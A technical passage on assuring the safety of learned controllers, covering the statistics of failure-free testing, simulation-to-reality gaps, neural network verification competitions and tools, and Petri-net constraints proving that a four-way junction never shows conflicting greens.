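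The UN rules require driverless vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and report on how the vehicles perform in service. A co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session notes in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft sets no single performance figure. Manufacturers therefore have to decide how much testing is enough and defend that decision to an assessor.

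### What a clean test record proves

Suppose each test run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a junction controller gets through 1,000 simulated rush hours without ever leaving a side road blocked, it may still block one in every 333. The worry is not only theoretical, since at least one learned controller has passed 1,000 simulated runs and then failed certification.

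For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives a failure-free test time of 3 divided by the target rate. The IEC 61508 levels then require:

| Level | Highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

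Testing a thousand identical units in parallel would cut the 3,400 years to 3.4, but a single failure would raise the required total from 30 million hours to about 47 million.

Such a test also often rejects systems that meet the target. A controller whose true failure rate is exactly the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour has only a 5% chance of getting through 30 million hours without a failure. The chance is 22% if its rate is half the target, and 74% if its rate is a tenth of the target. A manufacturer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either a system much better than the target or a much longer test that tolerates some failures.

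Existing protection systems can shorten the test. Suppose an independent device catches 99 out of 100 dangerous actions. The learned controller can then produce one dangerous action every 100,000 hours, and the installation still meets the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Showing this takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months at 100 junctions. The shorter test depends on the device and the controller failing independently. If both rely on the same camera, fog can make them fail together, and the device may catch far fewer than 99 in 100 of the dangerous actions that result.

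Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied this arithmetic to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse, its developer would need about 275 million miles, or 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

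Fulton and Platzer cite that report in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018) when they call testing alone intractable for systems in open environments, such as self-driving cars. That conclusion is fair for deaths if a developer has to supply the evidence before launch, but it is too strong for more common events. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The same formula then gives 3.9 million miles, which a modest fleet can drive in a few months.

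The figure of 275 million miles also depends on assuming that every mile carries the same risk, that failures are independent, that the test miles resemble the miles in service, and that the software never changes. Real test records seldom satisfy these assumptions. An assessor learns much less from an hour at a junction at three in the morning than from an hour of rush-hour traffic in the rain. Identical copies of a controller share faults, so a heavy snowfall could make 100 of them fail on the same day. If engineers correct a fault after 200 million miles, the miles driven before the fix are evidence about a program that is no longer in service.

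### Why a pass may not carry over

Learned controllers accumulate most of their hours in simulation. Chen and colleagues note that researchers call the mismatch between simulator and reality the reality gap. One remedy they describe is to vary the simulated sensors and actuators at random during training, so that the policy does not depend on one exact setting. Reinforcement learning makes the gap more serious because training favours any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator.

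Kadian, Truong and colleagues measured how well success in simulation predicts success on a real robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). They scanned a laboratory to build a virtual copy, then ran nine navigation programs in the copy and on a robot in the real laboratory. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The programs had learned to slide along walls, which the simulator allowed but the real robot could not do. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. A developer who submits simulated results should also submit a comparison of this kind, because without it an assessor cannot tell whether a better simulated score means a better controller.

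Conditions can also change after the test. A new school can alter the traffic at a junction, or a supplier can ship slightly heavier parts to a factory. Montana and colleagues' simulated reactor controller, for example, failed when sensor errors were much larger than in training. Before relying on a test record, an assessor should ask for the range of each input during the test and find out what the installation does when an input leaves that range.

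Retraining creates a new controller, even if the training program and data stay the same, because training involves random choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average results differed so much that they looked like results from two different algorithms. Test results therefore apply only to the set of weights tested, not to the training method.

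The speed-limit system on Interstate 24 shows how much testing is needed to put a limit on the fault rate. Each new version is tested on live data for a month across 67 gantries, or about 48,000 gantry-hours. If no faults occurred and the hours were independent, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that faults occur no more than once in 16,000 gantry-hours, which is once in ten days across the whole road. That may be good enough for errors in an advisory speed limit, but not for traffic signals that show green to conflicting streams of traffic.

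Small changes in the input can also flip a decision. If a deep Q-network scores "keep north green" at 5.14 and "switch to east" at 5.12, one more car or a slightly wrong detector reading can reverse the choice. This is harmless where both actions are acceptable. But *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) showed that changes to the screen image too small for a person to notice, calculated to do the most damage, could sharply lower the scores of trained game-playing policies. Ordinary sensor noise would seldom produce the same combination of changes, so a policy can pass a very long test with random noise and still have these weak points. Finding them, or showing that there are none, requires a method that searches all the inputs within a given range.

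### What fleets can show

Despite these limits, road testing has an advantage over any proof because it measures the real sensors, brakes, weather and drivers, including factors that nobody thought to model. Fulton and Platzer, who argue for formal verification, acknowledge that verification gives high confidence only if reality matches the verified model.

Large fleets also accumulate hours quickly. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If all of them ran the same software for ten hours a day, they would complete 30 million hours in about a year. They run software from several companies, so any one system accumulates fewer hours.

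The largest published record of driverless operation with a crash comparison comes from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
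| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's record includes about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap, since the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about nine. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver runs into the Waymo car.

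Waymo's total mileage is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it does not complete their test, because the published categories combine deaths with serious injuries and because Waymo changed its software and expanded to new cities along the way. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the total is about 11 million hours, roughly a third of what a failure-free demonstration of 10⁻⁷ per hour would need.

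Waymo selected and analysed these data itself, although it uses crash reports that US law requires and publishes the underlying files. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes the method in a peer-reviewed journal. IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute, published an independent check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, in July 2026. It reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. It also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure for its longer period.

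The institute's results also show how much such a comparison depends on judgement and local conditions. Its researchers had short reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. They had to judge which of these a human driver would have reported, and they kept 22%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

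Human crash data are also incomplete, because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its benchmark for crashes with any injury, but not in those for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its advantage in those two categories probably looks smaller than it is. Waymo also adjusts for where in a city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. None of its cities gets much snow, so its record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

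The benchmark is also the average of all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or distracted. The UN rules compare an automated car with a competent driver, which is a harder standard. Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough in a safety case before each release, then uses crash data to check that judgement. It does not claim that the crash data prove the cars safe enough. The assessor of a first deployment has to decide without such data.

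Developers can collect some real-world evidence before launch by feeding live data to a controller that is not yet allowed to act, as the engineers did on Interstate 24. This exposes the controller to real sensors and traffic, but it does not test the closed loop, because decisions that nobody carries out cannot affect the next state. A signal controller's decisions might look sensible for a month in this mode, but once it operates the signals, it could create kinds of queues that never appeared in the live data.

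A fleet record also covers the whole vehicle, including its sensors, its predictions of what others will do, its route planning, its brakes and any fixed rules that override a bad choice. A learned policy could often choose badly while the other parts prevented crashes, just as the safety guards on Interstate 24 correct the speed limits a learned policy sets there before drivers see them. If a manufacturer put the same policy into a vehicle with different sensors or weaker guards, the old crash record would not show how the policy would behave in the new vehicle.

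## Checking the trained network directly

An engineer who has a trained network's weights can analyse the network mathematically, instead of running it, to show that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. For the junction controller, the range might be all queue lengths within one car of the detector readings, and the condition might be that "keep north green" still has the highest value. A proof would show that the controller makes the same decision throughout that range.

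Such a proof covers one decision, whereas a proof about the closed loop must cover many in a row. Both are hard, but tools for single decisions are much more advanced.

### Units that are on or off

Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"), so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If an engineer fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can then determine whether that formula ever breaks the condition.

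However, different inputs switch on different units. If n units could be either on or off within the range, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns to check. If the junction controller's two internal layers of 64 units each are all ReLUs, that makes up to 2¹²⁸ patterns, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that checked a billion patterns a second would need about 10²² years to check them all.

Better programming alone is unlikely to remove this difficulty. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but nobody knows a method that finds a counterexample, or rules one out, in reasonable time for every network. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

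For one set of test problems in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the designer translated random logic puzzles into small ReLU networks. A network has an input that produces a particular output only if its puzzle has a solution, so any tool that can verify all such networks can also solve all such puzzles.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical questions are easier. Over a narrow range of inputs, most units are either always on or always off. If only 20 of the junction controller's 128 units can switch, about a million on/off patterns remain, which a computer can check. Tools therefore start with a quick calculation of which units can switch.

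### Bounds worked by hand

They do this by bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. A tiny network with two units shows how it works and where it loses precision:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1, so adding their ranges gives a y between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because y is the absolute value of x. The calculation includes the case where both units output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

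A range that is too wide is still safe to use. The range [0, 2] proves that y stays below 3, but it neither proves nor disproves that y stays at or below 1.5, even though y does.

Splitting the input at x = 0 recovers the lost precision. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and the first outputs between 0 and 1, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is off and the second outputs between 0 and 1, so y again lies in [0, 1]. Combining the two cases gives the exact output range, [0, 1].

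The leading tools also use a better bound than a plain range. They keep a straight line above and below each unit's output, written in terms of x. Over the interval, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these lines, x cancels and the upper bound on y is exactly 1, with no split. The lines still have some slack, since at x = 0 the first line gives ½ although the unit outputs 0. In a deeper network, that slack carries into the next layer.

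### Branch and bound

Most tools combine bounds with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the current piece of the input range.
2. If the bounds satisfy the requirement, mark the piece as proved.
3. Otherwise run the network on some inputs from the piece. If one breaks the requirement, stop and report it as a counterexample.
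4. If none does, split the piece in two and start again on each half.

Proving y ≤ 1.5 for the small network above with plain ranges takes one split. No amount of splitting can prove y ≤ 0.9, because x = 1 gives y = 1, and trying that input ends the search.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. The junction controller has 16, and halving each one once produces 65,536 pieces. For networks with many inputs, tools usually split on a unit instead. They treat the unit as on in one branch and off in the other. Once every unit is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, so for a ReLU network the procedure always reaches an answer in principle. In the worst case, it has to check every pattern of on and off units, which it was meant to avoid. NeuralSAT, a tool from George Mason University, shortens the search with a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination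 of on and off units is impossible, it records the conflict and skips other branches that contain it.

### What the tools can solve

The annual competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe compares tools on the same tasks. Each task consists of a network, a condition and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that every benchmark, or group of related tasks, counts equally. They usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if they can reproduce it by running the network on the counterexample.

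Seven tools took part in the 2025 ranking, and the main track had 16 benchmarks with 2,699 tasks in total:

| Rank | Tool | Tasks solved | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| 6 | nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
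| 7 | SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

The ranking and the solved tasks use the strict check, and the wrong answers include violations reported without a valid counterexample.

The winner solved 95% of the tasks, but 40% of them came from one benchmark with two small sentence classifiers, and the winner solved all of those. The 124 tasks it did not solve all involve image classifiers. Its developers had proposed four of the 16 benchmarks, although other competitors also contributed some.

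Verification tools did well on small control networks. One benchmark contains 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. When researchers first posed these problems, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of just under two minutes per task. Another benchmark uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Its designers joined the controller to a network that generates the camera images, which reduced the input to four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that represent the surroundings. Six of the seven tools solved all 60 tasks, but the taxiing results cover only images that the generator can produce.

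The size of the network matters less than one might expect. In the competition's second track, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 tasks for an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some tasks varied only a single pixel. A benchmark for indoor robots allows the camera to move by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A developer who reports that a network is "verified" should therefore say for what range of inputs. To be useful at a junction, for example, a proof should cover a detector error of one car, not just a thousandth of a car.

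The next VNN-COMP was scheduled for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon, so it is worth checking for newer results before choosing a tool.

### Rounding and false proofs

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs from the same input on two machines.

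In 2025 this affected the competition for the first time, when the organisers found counterexamples that broke the requirement on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once with a strict check and once with a tolerant one. The strict check accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the requirement when the organisers rerun it. The tolerant check also accepts one that falls short of breaking it by up to one millionth.

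Some of the extra errors in the last column of the table are more serious than rounding. One benchmark has a counterexample deliberately hidden in each of its 50 tasks, so any proof of safety there probably comes from a bug in the tool. NeuralSAT reported 12 such proofs and CORA 18. The strict scoring credited these as correct, while the tolerant scoring penalised them. On another benchmark of 200 image-classification tasks, NNV reported 190 as safe and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 tasks. NNV still came first on that benchmark under the strict scoring.

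SobolBox made far more errors than the others because it doesn't compute guaranteed bounds. It samples inputs, searches near those with the most extreme outputs, and reports the network as safe if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Under the tolerant check, 437 of its 1,494 answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

When a tool reports a violation, it gives an input that anyone can rerun to check the result, but a report of safety currently has to be taken on trust. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until tools produce such proofs, an assessor can ask the developer to confirm a safety result with a second tool that works differently.

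The developer can also guard against rounding errors by proving the requirement with a margin larger than the rounding error on the actual hardware, for instance that the chosen action scores at least 0.001 higher than any other. The developer should also verify the exact version of the network that goes into service. Engineers often convert a trained network to a less precise number format to run it on a small computer, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to the converted one. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds allow for floating-point rounding, which most of the other teams don't mention in their descriptions.

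### From one decision to a whole run

To verify the closed loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states. It bounds the actions the network could choose anywhere in that set, then bounds the states those actions could lead to, and uses the result as the starting set for the next step. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the requirement holds for every starting state up to the last step computed. The exact reachable set is generally too hard to compute, so tools compute a larger set that contains it, and the extra states are carried into the next step.

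Suppose a simplified car-following controller halves the difference between the actual gap and the desired gap at every step. If x is that difference in metres, the correction is u = −x/2 and the new difference is x + u = x/2. A car that starts within 1 metre of the desired gap is therefore within half a metre of it after one step.

A tool that uses plain ranges would calculate that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −½ and ½, so their sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. It ignores the fact that u always works against x. At each further step the computed set grows by half, while the true one shrinks by half:

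| Steps | True largest difference (m) | Computed largest difference (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 58 |

Suppose the requirement is that the gap never differs from its target by more than 5 metres. The controller easily meets it, but the computation can't confirm this beyond four steps. "Not verified" doesn't mean "unsafe". To show that a controller is unsafe, a tool has to produce a run that breaks the requirement. If it finds neither a proof nor such a run, it should report the result as "unknown".

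Linear bounds also help here because they preserve the relationship between x and u. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) describes two further remedies. A tool can treat several steps as one long formula, which avoids a new approximation at every step, or it can split the starting set into smaller pieces. Both give tighter results but take more computing time. A controller that pulls the system back strongly also shrinks some of the excess, so a well-damped loop is usually easier to verify than one that barely stays within its limits.

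### Results for neural controllers

Sasaki and colleagues report on the 2026 round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for closed-loop verification. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, all of which involve moving bodies such as cars, aircraft and pendulums. The table shows the results for a selection, with the time each successful proof took:

| Benchmark | State variables | Internal layers × units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
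|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof | no result |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s | 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 s | 58 min | unknown | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | unknown | no result | unknown | no result |

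In the car-following benchmark, both cars start at 30 to 32 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres apart. The front car then brakes, and for the next 5 seconds the controller must keep the car behind at a distance of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. The controller decides every tenth of a second, so the proof covers 50 consecutive decisions from every starting state in the range. The scenario is mild, because the front car brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, far less than in an emergency stop, and the following car starts with at least 25 metres more than the required distance.

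Sasaki and colleagues name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two of the 12 benchmarks, robot navigation and spacecraft docking, and both were difficult to verify. The navigation controller has as many internal units as the junction controller but only four inputs. The robot starts in a square 0.2 units wide and must avoid one obstacle for 6 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the square into 640 pieces to prove this for the controller with standard training. It needed only 25 pieces for a second controller, which had been trained on sets of states rather than single states, so verifiability depends partly on how engineers train the network.

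The docking problem has stayed unsolved for at least two years, although simulated runs look stable. The spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement. The starting set may also contribute. At its worst corner, the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, a margin of less than 2%, so even a slight overestimate in the computed set of states crosses the limit. When the JuliaReach team halved the range of starting speeds, the tool proved in 7 seconds that the spacecraft meets the requirement.

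An "unknown" result can reflect the tool's limits more than the controller's. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach could not prove the requirement for the full starting set, but two other tools could. JuliaReach succeeded only with a set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. An assessor should check the starting set even when the result is positive. CORA's results list a benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart as verified, but with an asterisk, because the proof covers ranges only 40% as wide as specified in each of four dimensions, or less than 3% of the original volume. This controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the excess can build up over 500 steps.

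Results can also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing. In most benchmarks the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between, but immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously. In a single-pendulum benchmark, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement, whereas immrax found a run that breaks it. Both answers can be right, because the tools analyzed different closed loops. A real controller runs at fixed intervals and also has some delay, so a developer has to show that the model matches this timing.

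None of the networks has more than a thousand units or five internal layers, and none of the controllers has more than 12 inputs. Progress has also slowed. In 2025 five tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks, according to Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues' *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same tasks, some of them faster. The methods also suit motion described by equations better than they suit a junction, where cars arrive one by one at unpredictable times and the order of the signal phases matters.

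### Runs of any length

The proofs in ARCH-COMP cover only a fixed time, such as 5 seconds for the car that follows another. To cover runs of any length, an engineer needs a region of safe states that the system cannot leave in a single step. Engineers can propose such a region along with the controller, or take one from a separate proof about the equations of motion and check only that the network keeps the system inside it.

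A single-decision tool can check this if the engineer builds the equations of motion into the network. The 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe had two benchmarks of this kind. In one, a second network marks out the safe region for control problems with two to six state variables, and the tool has to check every state within stated limits. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 tasks, confirming six of the regions and refuting the other six. NeuralSAT solved 10, and CORA gave one wrong answer.

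The other benchmark concerns stability. A Lyapunov function assigns every state a number that falls at each step until the system settles, which proves that it does settle. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, α,β-CROWN confirmed this condition in 68 tasks and found violations in 12. No other tool solved any of these tasks. The networks have only 275 weights. One of them approximates the quadrotor's real dynamics, so the result applies to that approximation.

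### Networks too large to prove

Nath and colleagues say closed-loop proofs are practical only for networks of up to a few hundred units, while the motion planners they study have millions. They therefore leave the large network out of the proof. The planner proposes a path, and a small network with at most 100 units steers the robot along it. A tool then verifies the small network on that path for a range of starting positions and disturbances. The robot carries a library of paths that have passed and uses one close to what the planner would have chosen. The proofs don't cover paths outside the library. Nath and colleagues tested the method on simulated ground robots and quadcopters, and on one real wheeled robot.

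Statistical methods can handle the large network itself, but they offer a weaker guarantee. In conformal prediction, for example, an engineer might record the smallest gap to the car in front in each of 99 simulated drives. If the next drive comes from the same source, each of the 100 drives is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the next one has a smaller gap than all the others is at most 1 in 100. This holds for a network of any size because the calculation uses only the recorded gaps.

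The result is a probability for the next drive, averaged over all the sets of 99 drives the engineer might have recorded, so an unlucky set can understate the risk. Bringing the chance down to one in ten million would take about ten million drives, so the method has the same limits as ordinary testing.

The argument also fails if the next drive differs systematically from the recorded ones. Nath and colleagues note that this often happens in feedback control, where conditions change over time and each action affects later data. An adaptive version of the method drops the assumption, but it guarantees only the average over a long period. A signal controller could satisfy that guarantee and still fail repeatedly during one week of snow. Other statistical methods estimate the reachable set from simulated runs, but the number of runs needed rises quickly with their length.

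Some tools offer both approaches. NNV can compute guaranteed bounds, but also includes a method based on conformal prediction for larger networks. When a developer submits a result from such a tool, an assessor should ask which method produced it, because "verified" may refer to a proof or to a probability.

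## Building a formal model of the permitted behaviour

If a network is too large to verify, an engineer can instead limit which actions it may take in each situation, and prove that every sequence of actions within those limits meets the requirement. For the four-way junction, the model of these limits is small enough to check by hand.

### From a rule to a formula

A road authority might require that conflicting directions never have green at the same time. Before a program can check this, an engineer has to decide which directions conflict and whether yellow counts as green. The basic statements, such as "light 1 is green", must each be true or false in any given state. Temporal logic has the operators □ (always), ◇ (eventually), ○ (at the next step) and U (until) for combining them.

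| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Lights 1 and 2 are never green together | □ (¬g₁ ∨ ¬g₂) |
| Every red at light 1 is followed by a green | □ (r₁ → ◇ g₁) |
| After green, light 1 stays green or turns yellow | □ (g₁ → ○ (g₁ ∨ y₁)) |
| No walk signal until someone presses the button | (¬w U b) ∨ □ ¬w |

The letters g, y and r stand for green, yellow and red, w for "the walk signal is on" and b for "someone is pressing the button". The last formula needs its second half, □ ¬w, because U requires the button to be pressed at some point. Without □ ¬w, a night when nobody pressed the button would break the rule.

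Small differences in how a requirement is worded can change which behaviour it permits. A light that sticks on yellow satisfies "every red is followed by a green" from then on, because it never turns red again. The stricter formula □◇g₁, which requires the light to be green infinitely often, rules out this fault. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues also list "at least one light is always green" as a possible requirement for two traffic lights. A real junction could not meet it, because all the lights must be red briefly while the last cars clear.

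### Places, tokens and transitions

The engineer also needs a model of what can happen. A Petri net, which Carl Adam Petri introduced in his 1962 dissertation, has five parts:

- places, drawn as circles, which hold tokens and represent conditions or stocks;
- transitions, drawn as bars, which represent events;
- arcs, each of which runs from a place to a transition or from a transition to a place;
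- a weight for each arc, usually 1, which is the number of tokens it moves;
- an initial marking, which gives the number of tokens in each place at the start.

A single firing rule governs the net's behaviour. A transition can fire if each of its input places holds at least as many tokens as the weight of the connecting arc. When it fires, it removes those tokens and adds tokens to its output places. Murata's *Petri Nets* illustrates this with a chemical reaction that takes two hydrogen tokens and one oxygen token and produces two water tokens. A transition that can fire does not have to, and something outside the net can make that choice, which in a controlled system can be a learned policy.

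The parts buffer needs two places, Parts and Free. At the start, Parts is empty and Free holds three tokens, one per slot. A delivery from the upstream machine moves a token from Free to Parts, and a removal by the downstream machine moves one back. When Free is empty, the delivery transition cannot fire, so the model never contains a fourth part. Murata gives this construction for any place with a limited capacity.

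Petri nets suit factories because production consists largely of separate events at irregular times, such as a part arriving or a machine finishing. Cai (2014) describes flexible manufacturing systems in these terms. A factory may also have a net already, since Sachweh and colleagues say that Petri nets are often available where companies keep standardised process models, though they give no figures. *Petri Nets and Industrial Applications*, a 1994 tutorial by Zurawski and Zhou, already surveyed mainly industrial uses. Sequential function charts, a common way to program factory controllers, also derive from Petri nets. But a chart drawn for planning usually shows only the normal order of work, so an engineer who wants to use it as a safety constraint has to add jams, restarts and manual interventions.

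The main alternative to a Petri net is a finite automaton, which is in one state at a time and moves between states when events occur. It corresponds to a Petri net with a single token in which every transition has one input and one output. Such a net can express a choice, but not an event that has to wait for two others. In a general net, an assembly step that needs a part from each of two buffers is one transition with two input places. An automaton would need a separate state for every combination of the two stock levels. If a net has finitely many markings, an automaton with one state per marking can describe the same behaviour, so the net's advantage is that it is much shorter to write and read.

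### The junction worked in full

Sachweh and colleagues group the junction's eight lanes into four pairs: traffic going straight on or right from north and south, the same from east and west, left turns from north and south, and left turns from east and west. Each pair conflicts with the other three. Their net has a Red place Rᵢ and a Green place Gᵢ for each pair i, and all four pairs share one place called Safe. At the start, Safe and the Red places hold one token each, and the Green places are empty.

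Following their description, each pair has two transitions:

| Transition | Change in Rᵢ | Change in Gᵢ | Change in Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair i turns green | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Pair i turns red | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The policy's nine actions are the eight transitions and doing nothing. When pair 1 is green, Safe is empty, so no other pair can turn green until pair 1 has turned red. Sachweh and colleagues also say that a green action automatically sets the other lanes to red, but in the net this takes two steps, as it does in their fixed baseline sequences.

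The proof relies on place invariants, which are weighted sums of tokens that no transition can change. Take Rᵢ + Gᵢ. When pair i turns green, the sum changes by −1 + 1 = 0, and when it turns red, by +1 − 1 = 0. The other pairs' transitions do not touch these two places. The sum is 1 at the start, so it is always 1:

Rᵢ + Gᵢ = 1 for each pair i

This means that each pair is always either red or green, and never both. The sum of Safe and all the Green places works the same way. A change to green takes one token from Safe and adds one to a Green place, and a change to red does the reverse. This sum also starts at 1, so

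Safe + G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄ = 1

No place can hold a negative number of tokens, so at most one Green place holds a token at any time, which means that at most one pair is green.

Four pairs that can each be red or green have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. The net can reach only five of them: all red, or exactly one pair green. The proof does not depend on queues, rewards or weights, so it holds whether the actions come from a well-trained network, a badly trained one or random choice. It assumes that every change to the lights goes through the net and that the lamps match the marking.

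A computer can find such sums without guessing. Saleh and Chiachio, in *Increasing the dependability of critical safety systems through Reinforcement learning*, set out the standard equation

M′ = M + Aᵀu

where M is the old marking, M′ the new one and u the number of times each transition fires. The matrix A has a row for each transition and a column for each place, and its entries are the changes in the table above. A list of weights y is a place invariant if Ay = 0, because then the weighted sum is the same for M and M′. For the junction, A has eight rows and nine columns. Each "turns red" row is the negative of a "turns green" row, so only four rows are independent. That leaves 9 − 4 = 5 independent invariants, which are the five sums above.

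### What the proof leaves out

The net allows a policy to keep pair 1 green for ever, or to switch between pairs 1 and 2 while pair 3 waits. "Every red is followed by a green" is therefore false for pair 3, even though the net is "live" in Murata's sense. Murata calls a net live if every transition can still fire at some later point, whatever has happened so far. Pair 3 could therefore still get a green, but a liveness requirement is met only if it eventually does. Showing that the net is live does not show that any queue is served.

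Replacing Safe with four Turn places that share a single token would make the pairs turn green in a fixed order. Pair 1 takes the token from Turn 1 when it turns green and puts it in Turn 2 when it turns red, and so on round the junction. Every pair then gets its turn, provided that no policy can stall the token for ever.

The net also leaves out pedestrians, so it doesn't represent the possible conflict between people crossing beside a green light and cars turning right on the same green. One remedy is a separate phase in which all cars stop and all pedestrians walk. A Walk place can take the Safe token just as a green does, and the same proof then shows that nobody has a walk signal while a pair of lanes is green.

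Yellow lights need one more place per pair. The change from green to yellow moves the pair's token from Gᵢ to Yᵢ but does not return the Safe token. Only the change from yellow to red returns it. The invariants become

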